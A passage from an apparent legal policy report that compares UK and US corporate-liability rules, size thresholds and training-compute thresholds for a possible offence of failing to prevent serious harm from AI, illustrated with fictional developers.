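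The gross disproportion test may be replaced. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that a judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum* (2011) called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, a change Nail's law firm had lobbied for. In UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised to clarify how proportionality applies to nuclear safety without reducing protection, and aimed to finish their reforms by the end of 2027. HSE is also reviewing its guidelines for inspectors. These reforms could change how much a safeguard may cost before a firm can refuse it, but neither the proposed test nor the ministers' statement mentions the firm's ability to pay.

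### Which rule suits catastrophic harm

The case for ignoring a firm's means is strongest when the possible harm is very large. A disaster hurts its victims just as badly when a small company causes it. The company also chose the activity and can stop if it cannot afford to do it safely. If limited means lowered the standard, investors would have a reason to put their most dangerous projects into small companies.

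However, many large-company procedures deal with problems that small firms do not have. A team of twelve can keep track of its own work without a reporting system, and could spend those hours on testing. A standard that only rich companies can meet would also leave them with less competition and less outside scrutiny. The health and safety test also requires some estimate of the risk. Engineers can draw on accident records for pipelines, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. If the possible harm is $100 billion, the expected loss is $10 million at a probability of one in ten thousand but $100,000 at one in a million, and a court would have to choose between such figures after the event.

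For new technology, HSE expects firms to follow existing good practice where it exists, then add any further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of major hazards, went further and called for precaution when serious harm was plausible but too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to settle the decision. A precautionary approach would suit AI better than a precise calculation, but it gives developers little idea of when they have done enough.

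The two laws are closer on paperwork than on cost. Health and safety law also spares the smallest firms some formalities, since employers must record the significant findings of their risk assessments only if they have at least five employees. This exemption does not lower the level of protection required, and a legislature could apply Slabe's proposal in a similar way. Skansen's experience is a warning not to take such exemptions too far, because a defendant that must prove what it did needs some record of it.

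Lab A has sixty people in one building, twice Skansen's staff. It could still argue, as Skansen did, that a firm of its size does not need elaborate procedures. It may not need a formal committee for every decision, and a named safety lead with a short written test plan might be enough. But a jury would want to know what the lab did about the dangers of this particular model, and a general commitment to responsible AI would do little to show that.

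Suppose an extra safeguard would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected benefit is $1 million, so under the health and safety test, with a factor of ten, Lab A might have to spend up to $10 million. That is half its annual revenue, but less than 1% of what it has spent on AI. Lab A can clearly afford this, so the choice of rule matters less to it than its low revenue suggests, unless a court applying the Bribery Act approach looked only at headcount.

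ONR ignores a company's wealth but counts lost profit as part of the sacrifice. If postponing a release for a week cost each developer a week's revenue, the sacrifice would be about $385,000 for Lab A and $385 million for Company B. The test could then require a longer delay from Lab A, the smaller company, for the same reduction in risk. However, Company B's 200 million users might add enough risk to reverse this result.

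For Firm C, the same $10 million safeguard would cost five years' revenue. A court following the Bribery Act approach might accept something cheaper from a twelve-person firm, but the ministry's insistence on robust outcomes and the Skansen verdict make that risky to rely on. Under the health and safety test, the price would be no excuse. If Firm C had only taught the model to sort invoices, without making it more dangerous, the test might require very little of the firm. If the training had made the model more useful for building weapons, the firm could look for an equally effective safeguard, or keep the model on its own servers and restrict who used it. If it could do neither, it could not let anyone outside the firm use the model.

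## How US sentencing rules and prosecutors adjust for company size

In the United States, Skansen could not normally have escaped conviction by proving that its procedures were adequate. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of crimes that its employees and other agents commit while working for it, even if it tried hard to prevent them. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme, the American term for preventive procedures, when deciding whether to charge the company, and judges consider it when setting the fine.

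The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines on fines, and its chapter on organisations took effect in November 1991. *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Jackson and Grilli) traces how compliance programmes became part of the chapter and counts only two comprehensive revisions in its first 26 years. In a review after three decades, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) described the approach as "carrot and stick", with lower fines for companies that police themselves and higher fines for those whose managers tolerate crime. Judges have to calculate the range the guidelines produce but can sentence outside it.

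The text in force in December 2026 is the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), with amendments effective 1 November 2026. It applies to nonprofits and unincorporated groups as well as companies, so Collective D might count as an organisation under it.

### What counts as an effective programme

A programme earns a lower fine only if it meets the definition in section 8B2.1 of the guidelines. At a minimum, the organisation must:

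1. set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior executive with overall responsibility for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
3. make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority;
4. train its directors, its staff and, where appropriate, its agents;
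5. monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the programme periodically, and give staff a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation;
6. back the programme with incentives and discipline;
7. respond to any crime it discovers and take steps to prevent another.

A company must periodically assess which crimes its business makes likely and adjust each element of its compliance programme to match. A programme can qualify even if it failed to stop the crime in question, provided it is generally effective.

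Small organisations have to meet all seven requirements, and the Commission expects "the same degree of commitment" from them as from large ones, but they can use less formality and fewer resources. A small company's board can manage compliance directly instead of supervising others who do. Managers can train staff at informal meetings and look for problems as they walk around the workplace. Existing employees can do the compliance work, and the company can copy a well-regarded programme from a similar organisation.

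The last suggestion is hard for Lab A to follow because it is unclear which organisations are similar to it. Another sixty-person software firm is similar in size, but Company B has a more similar model. If Lab A copied the software firm, it would probably not test whether its model could help someone cause serious harm. The Commission also counts it against an organisation if it ignores applicable industry practice or government standards, which should move Lab A closer to Company B's testing but not its bureaucracy.

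### Calculating the fine

The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a table figure based on the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the table's figures to reflect inflation, and they now run from $10,000 to $200 million. The old table still applies to offences committed between November 2015 and October 2026.

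Both gain and loss could affect the base fine for an AI offence. Gain includes money saved, and the Commission gives the example of a defence contractor that did not test its product as required. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have gained what the tests would have cost. The loss from a disaster could be much larger. If it were $1 billion, a reckless developer's base fine could be that amount, while a negligent developer's would be only the table figure or its own gain. Company size would not affect this difference.

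Size enters at the next step, the culpability score. Every organisation starts with five points. The judge adds points for a criminal record, for violating a court order and for obstructing justice, and also for employees, as follows:

| Employees | Points added | Whose involvement counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 | Any manager with substantial discretion |
| 50 or more | 2 | Any manager with substantial discretion |
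| 200 or more | 3 | A senior executive, or managers throughout the organisation |
| 1,000 or more | 4 | A senior executive, or managers throughout the organisation |
| 5,000 or more | 5 | A senior executive, or managers throughout the organisation |

Only the highest applicable row counts. Involvement means taking part in the crime, condoning it, or failing to investigate despite clear warning signs, so a company could gain points if an executive saw alarming test results and asked no questions. If nobody with that authority was involved, the company gets no extra points, whatever its headcount. The same scale applies to a unit within a company, so involvement by the head of a 200-person division can add three points.

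The US Sentencing Commission gives two reasons for adding more culpability points for larger companies. First, professional managers of a large company abuse a position of trust when they take part in a crime. Second, if managers tolerate crime, the risk of further crime grows with the size of the company. Neither reason depends on how dangerous the company's products are.

The judge then subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance programme, unless it unreasonably delayed reporting the offence. The company can also lose up to five points by reporting itself, cooperating and accepting responsibility. The final score sets two multipliers, which turn the base fine into a range. The multipliers are 0.05 and 0.20 for a score of zero or less, 1 and 2 for a score of five, and 2 and 4 for a score of ten or more.

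### A $10 million base fine

Suppose that Lab A and Company B have no previous record, get no credit for cooperation, and each face a base fine of $10 million, the figure for offence level 27 in the new table.

| Who committed the crime | Company | Without a programme | With an effective programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior employee | Lab A (60 staff) | 5 points: $10–20 million | 2 points: $4–8 million |
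| A junior employee | Company B (8,000 staff) | 5 points: $10–20 million | 2 points: $4–8 million |
| A senior executive | Lab A (60 staff) | 7 points: $14–28 million | 4 points: $8–16 million, if it overcomes the presumption |
| A senior executive | Company B (8,000 staff) | 10 points: $20–40 million | Normally still 10 points: $20–40 million |

When a junior employee is responsible, company size makes no difference. When an executive is responsible, Company B normally cannot claim the reduction for its programme. Because Lab A has fewer than 200 employees, the judge instead presumes that its programme was ineffective, but Lab A can try to prove otherwise.

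Either company can avoid these restrictions by meeting four conditions. The person who runs the programme must report directly to the board. The programme must have found the offence before outsiders found it or were likely to. The company must have reported it promptly, and nobody who runs the programme can have been involved in the offence. If Company B met all four, its score would fall to seven, and it would probably earn a further reduction for reporting itself.

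The fourth condition may be the hardest for a small company to meet. The Commission lets a small company's board run the programme itself, but the company fails the condition if the director in charge of compliance is also the offender. It then has to persuade a judge that the programme was effective even though the offender ran it. Lab A would have little chance of a reduction unless someone else could block the offender's decisions, as at Skansen.

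Lab A's range is lower, but its fine of $14–28 million is 70–140% of its yearly revenue, while Company B's $20–40 million is 0.1–0.2%. If Lab A could not pay even in instalments, the judge could set a fine below the minimum, but only as far below as needed to avoid seriously endangering the company's survival. In a company with few owners, the judge can also take into account fines that those owners have paid for the same crime.

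Size also affects probation, a period in which a convicted company must meet conditions set by the court. The judge must order it if an organisation has at least 50 employees and no effective programme at the time of sentencing. Lab A meets that size threshold, but Firm C does not. The judge must also order probation whenever an organisation receives no fine, so a small developer with no money could still have to adopt proper safeguards, which would do more than the absolute discharge Skansen received.

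An AI offence would not automatically come under these rules on fines. They cover listed offences, such as fraud and bribery, but not environmental crimes, for which judges apply more general factors. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, but only 33% under these rules. If Congress created an AI offence without applying this scoring system to it, the Commission would have to decide whether to do so.

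### The Justice Department's three questions

Prosecutors can decline to charge a company, or settle with it, before any judge calculates a fine. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they assess a company's compliance programme by asking whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice.

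The department's prosecutors answer these questions for each company individually, without a formula, and consider its size, industry, geographic reach and regulation, among other factors. Small size can therefore count in a company's favour, and ample resources can count against it. Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, reports that the head of the Criminal Division, A. Tysen Duva, told a conference in October that boards must approve ample resources for compliance. A prosecutor could reasonably ask why Lab A, which has spent $1.5 billion on AI, has only one person working on safety, but would have less reason to ask that of Firm C.

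The September 2024 version of the Department of Justice's compliance guidance was the fifth, and it added questions about AI (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*). Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, advise companies that the department expects them to address AI risks before problems arise.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI in general. The guidance came from a task force that, according to Dille (2026), coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI.

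*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo under which companies should have rigorous controls to ensure that their AI works as planned, and should find and fix problems quickly. *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials emphasised controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring of a system's effects and independent testing. These measures all depend more on what the AI can do than on how many people the company employs, though a small lab might not have the staff for real-time monitoring.

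The memo is also limited as a comparison with failure-to-prevent offences, because prosecutors have no reason to evaluate even a poor safety programme unless they have a crime to charge. Smalley reports that the department will enforce existing law and does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. A developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon has not necessarily committed any existing federal crime.

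### What an AI offence could borrow

The Commission's treatment of small organisations would work well for AI developers' staff training, reporting and supervision. A twelve-person firm can discuss risks at a staff meeting, but informal walk-arounds will not reveal whether its model can help design a pathogen. Small developers should therefore have to test dangerous models formally.

The points for headcount would work badly for AI developers. They separate Company B from Lab A by three points, even though Company B's training compute is only five times greater, and they apply only when managers are involved. That condition suits a crime such as bribery, where the offender may be a salesperson hiding payments from the board. The decision to release an AI model usually comes from the top. If the offence were releasing a dangerous model, senior executives would nearly always have taken part,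 so Company B could seldom claim a reduction for its programme. If the offence were failing to stop outsiders from misusing the model, executives would not normally have taken part in the misuse, so the reduction would remain available.

Companies also have less incentive to adopt adequate procedures if these only lower the fine instead of providing a complete defence. In the junior employee example, an effective programme saves either company $6–12 million. This is 30–60% of Lab A's yearly revenue but at most 0.06% of Company B's, and the saving is probably much less than Company B would spend on a serious safety programme. A complete defence is worth more to a large company because it also avoids a conviction, after which the company could lose public contracts.

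Under the American approach, a careful developer can receive the same conviction as a careless one, so customers can learn little from the verdict about how the developer behaved. A careful developer's best protection is a prosecutor's decision not to charge it. For example, Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry practice, avoided criminal charges under a new corporate enforcement policy. But a US company cannot normally ask a court to review a decision to charge it, whereas a British company can put its procedures before a jury.

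The American approach does have the advantage of recognising partial efforts. A British jury has to decide whether procedures were adequate or not, and Ultra received no reduction for its earlier attempts at prevention. An American judge can choose a lower fine within the range for a company that met some but not all of the conditions for a reduction. A legislature could combine this with the British defence, so that adequate procedures prevent a conviction and incomplete ones lower the fine. Jurors would then have less reason to accept weak safeguards out of sympathy for a small developer, because the judge could consider its limited means when setting the fine.

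## Exempting smaller organisations: the UK fraud offence

American judges adjust a company's fine to its size, but companies of any size can be convicted. The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, applies only to large organisations. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation can be guilty if an associated person commits fraud to benefit it or its clients. Parliament spent much of 2023 debating whether the offence needed a size threshold and, if so, where to set it.

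### How the size test works

An organisation is large if it met at least two of these conditions in the financial year before the year of the fraud:

- more than 250 employees;
- turnover of more than £36 million;
- more than £18 million of assets on its balance sheet.

Because the test uses the previous year's figures, an organisation can work out its position as soon as it has closed its accounts. The employee figure is a monthly average of people with contracts of employment, so self-employed contractors do not count. The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024), the official assessment of the law's costs and benefits, explains that the thresholds came from company accounting law but do not change when that law does. They do not rise with inflation either, so unless ministers raise them, the test will gradually apply to organisations that are smaller in real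 terms.

A parent company must add its subsidiaries' figures to its own. If it does not first cancel out dealings between group companies, higher limits of £43.2 million for turnover and £21.6 million for assets apply. A small subsidiary of a large parent can also commit the offence if one of its own employees commits fraud to benefit the subsidiary. If Company B bought Lab A, Lab A would therefore lose its exemption without hiring anyone. A big investor that did not control Lab A would not normally count as its parent.

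The defence that no procedures could reasonably be expected is narrow. The Home Office quotes the tax authority's guidance on the equivalent defence for tax evasion, which accepts that an organisation may need no procedures if it has fully assessed its risks, found them extremely low and concluded that prevention would cost too much. The guidance adds that it will rarely be reasonable to have no risk assessment at all.

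### The argument in Parliament

The government added the offence to its Bill partway through Parliament and limited it to large organisations. According to UK Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill completes parliamentary scrutiny* (2023), the House of Lords voted 179 to 176 in June to remove the limit. MPs restored it on 4 September by 297 to 209 (Valerie Vaz MP, 2023). Lord Garnier, a Conservative barrister, then proposed exempting only the very smallest firms. After MPs rejected this by 276 to 210 (The London Economic), he offered to exempt small firms as well. The Lords backed him by majorities of 26 in September and 41 in October.

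The table applies each version to the four fictional organisations, converted at $1.33 to the pound. An organisation is exempt if it is within at least two of the three limits. The costs are the estimates ministers gave to Parliament.

| Who would be exempt | One-off cost to business | Yearly cost | Organisations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Lords, June) | About £4 billion | – | Lab A, Company B, Firm C |
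| Up to 10 employees, £632,000 turnover, £316,000 assets (Lords, September) | £1.5 billion | £192 million | Lab A, Company B, Firm C |
| Up to 50 employees, £10.2 million turnover, £5.1 million assets (Lords, October) | About £800 million | About £100 million | Lab A, Company B |
| Up to 250 employees, £36 million turnover, £18 million assets (the Act) | About £500 million | £60 million | Company B |

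Lab A escapes only under the version that Parliament enacted. Collective D escapes under all of them, as it probably would under section 7.

Garnier argued mainly from principle. *Commons Reasons* (2023), in Hansard, the official report of debates, records him saying that criminal law should apply to everybody in the same way, and that the Theft Act does not exempt burglars below a certain height. The comparison is weak because burglary is equally wrong whoever commits it, whereas section 199 punishes an organisation for not taking precautions, and Parliament often sets lighter requirements of that kind for small firms. Lord Agnew, who supported him, made a better comparison when he said that nobody exempts the makers of small cars from fitting seat belts.

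Garnier also argued that small firms did not need an exemption because the defence already protected them. He quoted the 2011 bribery guidance on small organisations (Hansard, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill Debate*, 2023). He estimated that a small or medium-sized firm would need to spend £2,000 to £4,000 on preparation, and that some would need to spend nothing. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption (2023) cited an average of £2,730 for such firms under the Bribery Act.

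Ministers replied with much larger totals. Kevin Hollinrake, the business minister, told MPs that exempting only the smallest firms would burden more than 450,000 businesses, according to Hansard. His figures work out to an extra one-off cost of about £2,200 per business, then less than £300 a year. So the two sides roughly agreed on the cost per firm, but disagreed about whether it was worth imposing on so many.

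The estimates were also weakly supported. When Sir Robert Buckland, a former law officer, asked where they came from, Hollinrake said the analysis was very similar to that for the bribery and tax evasion offences. The Home Office later wrote that no impact assessments or reviews of those offences seemed to exist. Its officials had relied on judgements about how long each task would take, which they had been unable to test with businesses.

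The minister also argued that prosecutors do not need the offence for small firms, because the fraudster is often the person in charge and the company can then be convicted of the fraud itself. Rushanara Ali, speaking for Labour, replied that the exemption harmed small firms by denying them a defence based on their procedures. She was right that procedures are no defence to fraud itself, but large firms are liable for it too, so the exemption leaves small firms no worse off.

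Critics also warned that fraudsters could exploit the threshold. Buckland predicted shell companies and "people of straw", and his colleague Sir Robert Neill feared a perverse incentive to channel fraud through small firms (Hansard, *Consideration of Lords message*, 2023). Kit Malthouse, who supported the government, wanted the threshold high enough for a firm crossing it to absorb the cost of complying. He described a firm that takes on one more employee and suddenly needs compliance advisers and new procedures.

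Another former law officer, Sir Jeremy Wright, suggested that low-risk firms could rely on the defence that it was not reasonable to expect them to have any procedures. According to Hansard, Hollinrake replied that they would first have to analyse their risks, and that any risk they found would call for procedures. This was the government's strongest reply, because a flexible standard spares a careful small firm most of the work but still requires it to check its risks.

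Dame Margaret Hodge, a Labour MP, said the exemption would leave only about 100 of Britain's 10,400 law firms within the offence. She gave the example of a criminal who breaks into a solicitor's emails and persuades a house buyer to pay a deposit into the wrong account. Hollinrake pointed out that the offence would not apply to that fraud whatever the firm's size, because the criminal did not intend to benefit the solicitor.

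On 25 October MPs rejected the last Lords version and did not adopt Hodge's compromise, which would have required a review of the threshold a year after the Bill became law. The Lords gave way that evening. Ministers pointed to a power in the Act to raise, lower or remove the size test by regulations, and Hansard's *Commons Amendments* (2023) records their promise to keep the test under review.

### Coverage, cost and enforcement so far

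The Home Office estimated that the offence covers about 24,900 organisations, counting each large subsidiary separately. Well over 99% of UK businesses are small or medium-sized, but large ones account for almost half of turnover and almost 40% of jobs. The Home Office considered using a newer official definition of a medium-sized business, which went up to 500 employees, but rejected it because it would have exempted roughly 11,000 more entities, close to half of those covered.

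The assessment's best estimate of the total cost was £874 million over ten years, within a range of £740 million to about £1 billion. Training makes up around 70% of this, because officials assumed that organisations without suitable training would put every employee through an hour-long course. On average, an organisation with 250 to 500 employees would spend about £8,500 at the start and £900 a year afterwards, while a larger one would spend about £30,100 and £3,100. Officials did not estimate the benefits because they had no reliable data on fraud by companies, so the assessment shows that the exemption saves money but not whether the savings outweigh the benefits lost by exempting smaller organisations.

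There have been no reported prosecutions. In August 2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote that the offence remained untested in the courts and that no company had made a deferred prosecution agreement over it. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) likewise described enforcement as limited. The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence about how the offence will work, because the offence covers only fraud committed since September 2025, the Serious Fraud Office will neither confirm nor deny investigations, and investigations can take years, as the eight-year bribery investigation into Ultra did. The Home Office has until September 2030 to complete its review, in which it must assess whether exempting smaller businesses undermined the law's aims.

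### What 200 more employees would change

Lab A has 60 employees and revenue of about £15 million, so it meets only the asset condition and is exempt despite its spending on AI. The asset condition is also a poor measure of that spending. A lab that buys its computers records them as assets, but a lab that rents the same computing power may record very little, and could spend just as much without meeting any of the conditions.

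Suppose a legislature used the same size test for an offence of failing to prevent serious harm from AI, and Lab A then hired 200 people, bringing it to 260 employees. It would then be large enough to meet two conditions, but the offence would not apply immediately. If Lab A's financial year is the calendar year and all the new staff started on 1 July 2027, its average headcount for 2027 would be 160, so it would stay exempt throughout 2028. The offence would first apply to it on 1 January 2029, eighteen months after the hiring, and it could train and release several models in that time.

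If the new employees were safety researchers, Lab A would become liable because it had tried to make its models safer, while a rival that kept its staff at 60 and tested nothing would stay exempt. Lab A could also stay under the limit by using contractors or AI agents to do the work. If the founders moved some staff into a second company that they owned directly and managed separately, the rule on groups might not apply, because neither company would be the other's parent. Growth in sales could end the exemption too, once revenue passed £36 million (about $48 million). Some American AI laws also use revenue, but with much higher figures and only for developers that pass a compute threshold.

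### Does the case for a size threshold apply to AI?

For fraud, as for bribery, size is a reasonable guide to risk, and this holds for false claims about AI safety testing. If a salesperson at Company B told a customer that a model had passed safety tests it never took, that could be fraud by false representation, and Company B would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures. Prosecutors could not use section 199 against Lab A for the same lie, but Lab A has only sixty staff, so fewer people might tell it. However, the damage a model can do when outsiders use it does not depend on how many people its developer employs.

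A size threshold would spare AI developers from estimating how dangerous their models are, but they would have more reason to stay below it than firms have under the fraud offence. The Home Office thought it very unlikely that fraud procedures would cost enough to put firms just above the threshold at a meaningful disadvantage. If serious safety testing cost £1 million a year, a lab with 245 employees and large assets would have a strong reason not to cross the threshold by hiring six more.

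The cost argument depends on whom the offence covers. If it applied to everyone who uses AI, it would reach hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses, and ministers' objections from 2023 would apply again. An offence limited to developers would reach far fewer. If 1,000 small developers each had to spend £100,000 on testing, the total would be £100 million, a tenth of the extra one-off cost that ministers refused to impose by extending the fraud offence to all but the smallest firms. But each developer would bear a much heavier burden than each of those firms, and some would have to stop developing AI.

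Saving prosecutors' time is a weaker reason for the exemption. The bribery offence has no size limit, and the Serious Fraud Office prosecuted it only three times in the offence's first thirteen years. The argument that prosecutors can already convict small firms works better for fraud, but it fails when a stranger misuses Lab A's model and nobody at Lab A has committed a crime. Exempting Lab A would then remove the only offence that fitted the case. An AI offence would also need a wider definition than section 199, which, as Hollinrake told Hodge, does not cover outsiders acting for themselves.

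A legislature could instead drop the size test and keep the defence that it was reasonable to have no procedures. If Firm C's extra training had added no danger, it could write a short assessment explaining why, and do little else. Lab A could not plausibly claim that its model needed no safeguards. Small developers would still have to check their risks, which was Hollinrake's objection, but a developer that trains or alters a model already knows a good deal about it. A size threshold would need a power like the UK's to change it by regulations, and a review much sooner than five years after the offence took effect.

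## Training compute as a threshold

Several AI laws already use training compute as a threshold. A threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) would cover Lab A, which the size test in the UK fraud offence misses.

Lawmakers like training compute as a threshold for practical reasons. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute before there is a model to test. Outsiders can, at least in principle, check the figure against cloud records. Compute also tracks ability to some extent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that predicted text better. But it adds that compute does not reliably predict how well a model performs any single task. A prosecution would usually concern one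 particular ability, such as helping someone design a weapon.

### Estimating a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual formula:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose Lab A rents 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 94 days. The Commission's worked example puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation:

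50,000 × 8.12 million × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 2×10^26

The run would pass 10^26 on day 47. Lab A could do this sum before it signed the rental contract.

A developer can also estimate compute from the model's design. For many language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens also give about 2×10^26 operations.

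In practice the two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and suggest that regulators ask for both and take the geometric mean. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 8×10^25 in good faith could therefore have used slightly more than 10^26.

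### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, so its provider has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

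The provider must estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It can then rebut the presumption with evidence, such as forecast test scores, that the model will be less capable than its compute suggests. The provider bears the burden of proof, as it does under the adequate procedures defence, but here the proof concerns the model's abilities rather than the provider's care. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model. It can also designate a model below the threshold.

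The American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^26 operations in 2023, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a model above the threshold or begun to train one, so the law can cover a developer from the first day of a training run. A revenue test then identifies the large frontier developers. California's definition does not include a way for developers to rebut their classification. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses 10^26.

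Lab A and Company B exceed both thresholds, and Collective D, at 10^24, exceeds neither. The model that Firm C adapted is above the European threshold but below the American one.

### What one developer has to count

California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification by the same developer. This later training can take a model over the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the main run. If Lab A used 9×10^25 operations on a main run and then trained in the same proportions, its total would be about 1.1×10^26.

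The Commission's guidelines are more detailed:

| Computation | Does it count towards the EU line? |
|---|---|
| The main run and later training by the provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data made by AI), including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
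| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments | No |
| Training a stronger model that then teaches this one | No |

If a compute threshold excludes safety tests, Lab A can test as much as it likes without moving closer to the threshold, whereas under the UK size test it could become liable by hiring safety researchers. One drawback of adding together the compute of merged models is that their abilities do not increase in proportion.

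### Four kinds of threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned a study of such questions in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The result was the work of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It sorts possible thresholds by what they measure:

| What it measures | Example for AI | Example from another law | When a developer can know |
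|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with up to 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Before training |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain only a limited amount of lead | After training |
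| Its impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users have extra duties | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose, such as headcount for an exemption meant to help start-ups, or test results for a rule meant to prevent misuse. They advise against using ordinary measures of company size for AI, since DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model. Such measures could also cover large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

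Test results and user numbers come too late to trigger some duties. A law cannot sensibly require careful handling of training data from a developer that learns only after release that it is covered. Citing experience in New York, Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

Compute does well on timing, but they would not rely on it alone. Text and image models use very different amounts of compute, and legislators may have to update the threshold often as methods become more efficient. Compute also does not measure how widely a developer distributes its model. They would use it, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers that deserve closer attention.

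### How capability escapes the count

A model can make up for less training compute by using more compute at run time, either reasoning through more steps or producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that does this extra work. None of the laws it reviews attaches duties to run-time compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, though the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure this.

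An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $1 to $10. Company B could not afford that for every question from 200 million users, but a person who wanted one dangerous answer could. A failure-to-prevent offence is concerned with that kind of user, and the person paying for the extra compute might have no connection with the developer.

Developers also keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less training. Erben and colleagues cite tests on school mathematics problems, where models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Specialised fine-tuning raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so this does not mean that they match large ones in general. But a fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of ability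 over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

Distillation speeds this up. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared this way of teaching reasoning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same compute budget, including run-time compute. Models taught to reason gave the best accuracy for the compute spent at 7 billion parameters and at 14 billion, the largest size in the study.

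Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in these ways can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A student model with abilities that would normally need 2×10^26 operations might therefore need 2×10^25, which is over the European threshold but well under the American one. If Lab A trained both models, it would remain a frontier developer in California because of the teacher, but a rival that trained a student on Lab A's outputs would not become one.

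Splitting a training run between companies may be an even simpler way to stay below the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the "person" has used or intends to use. If Lab A's founders owned two companies and each carried out half of a run of 1.8×10^26 operations, neither company would reach the threshold alone. The state's revenue test combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but its compute test does not mention affiliates. A court might still treat the two companies as one developer, but in a criminal case the founders could argue that any real doubt about the wording should be resolved in their favour. The EU guidelines deal with this better, because they treat later development on the provider's behalf as part of the same model.

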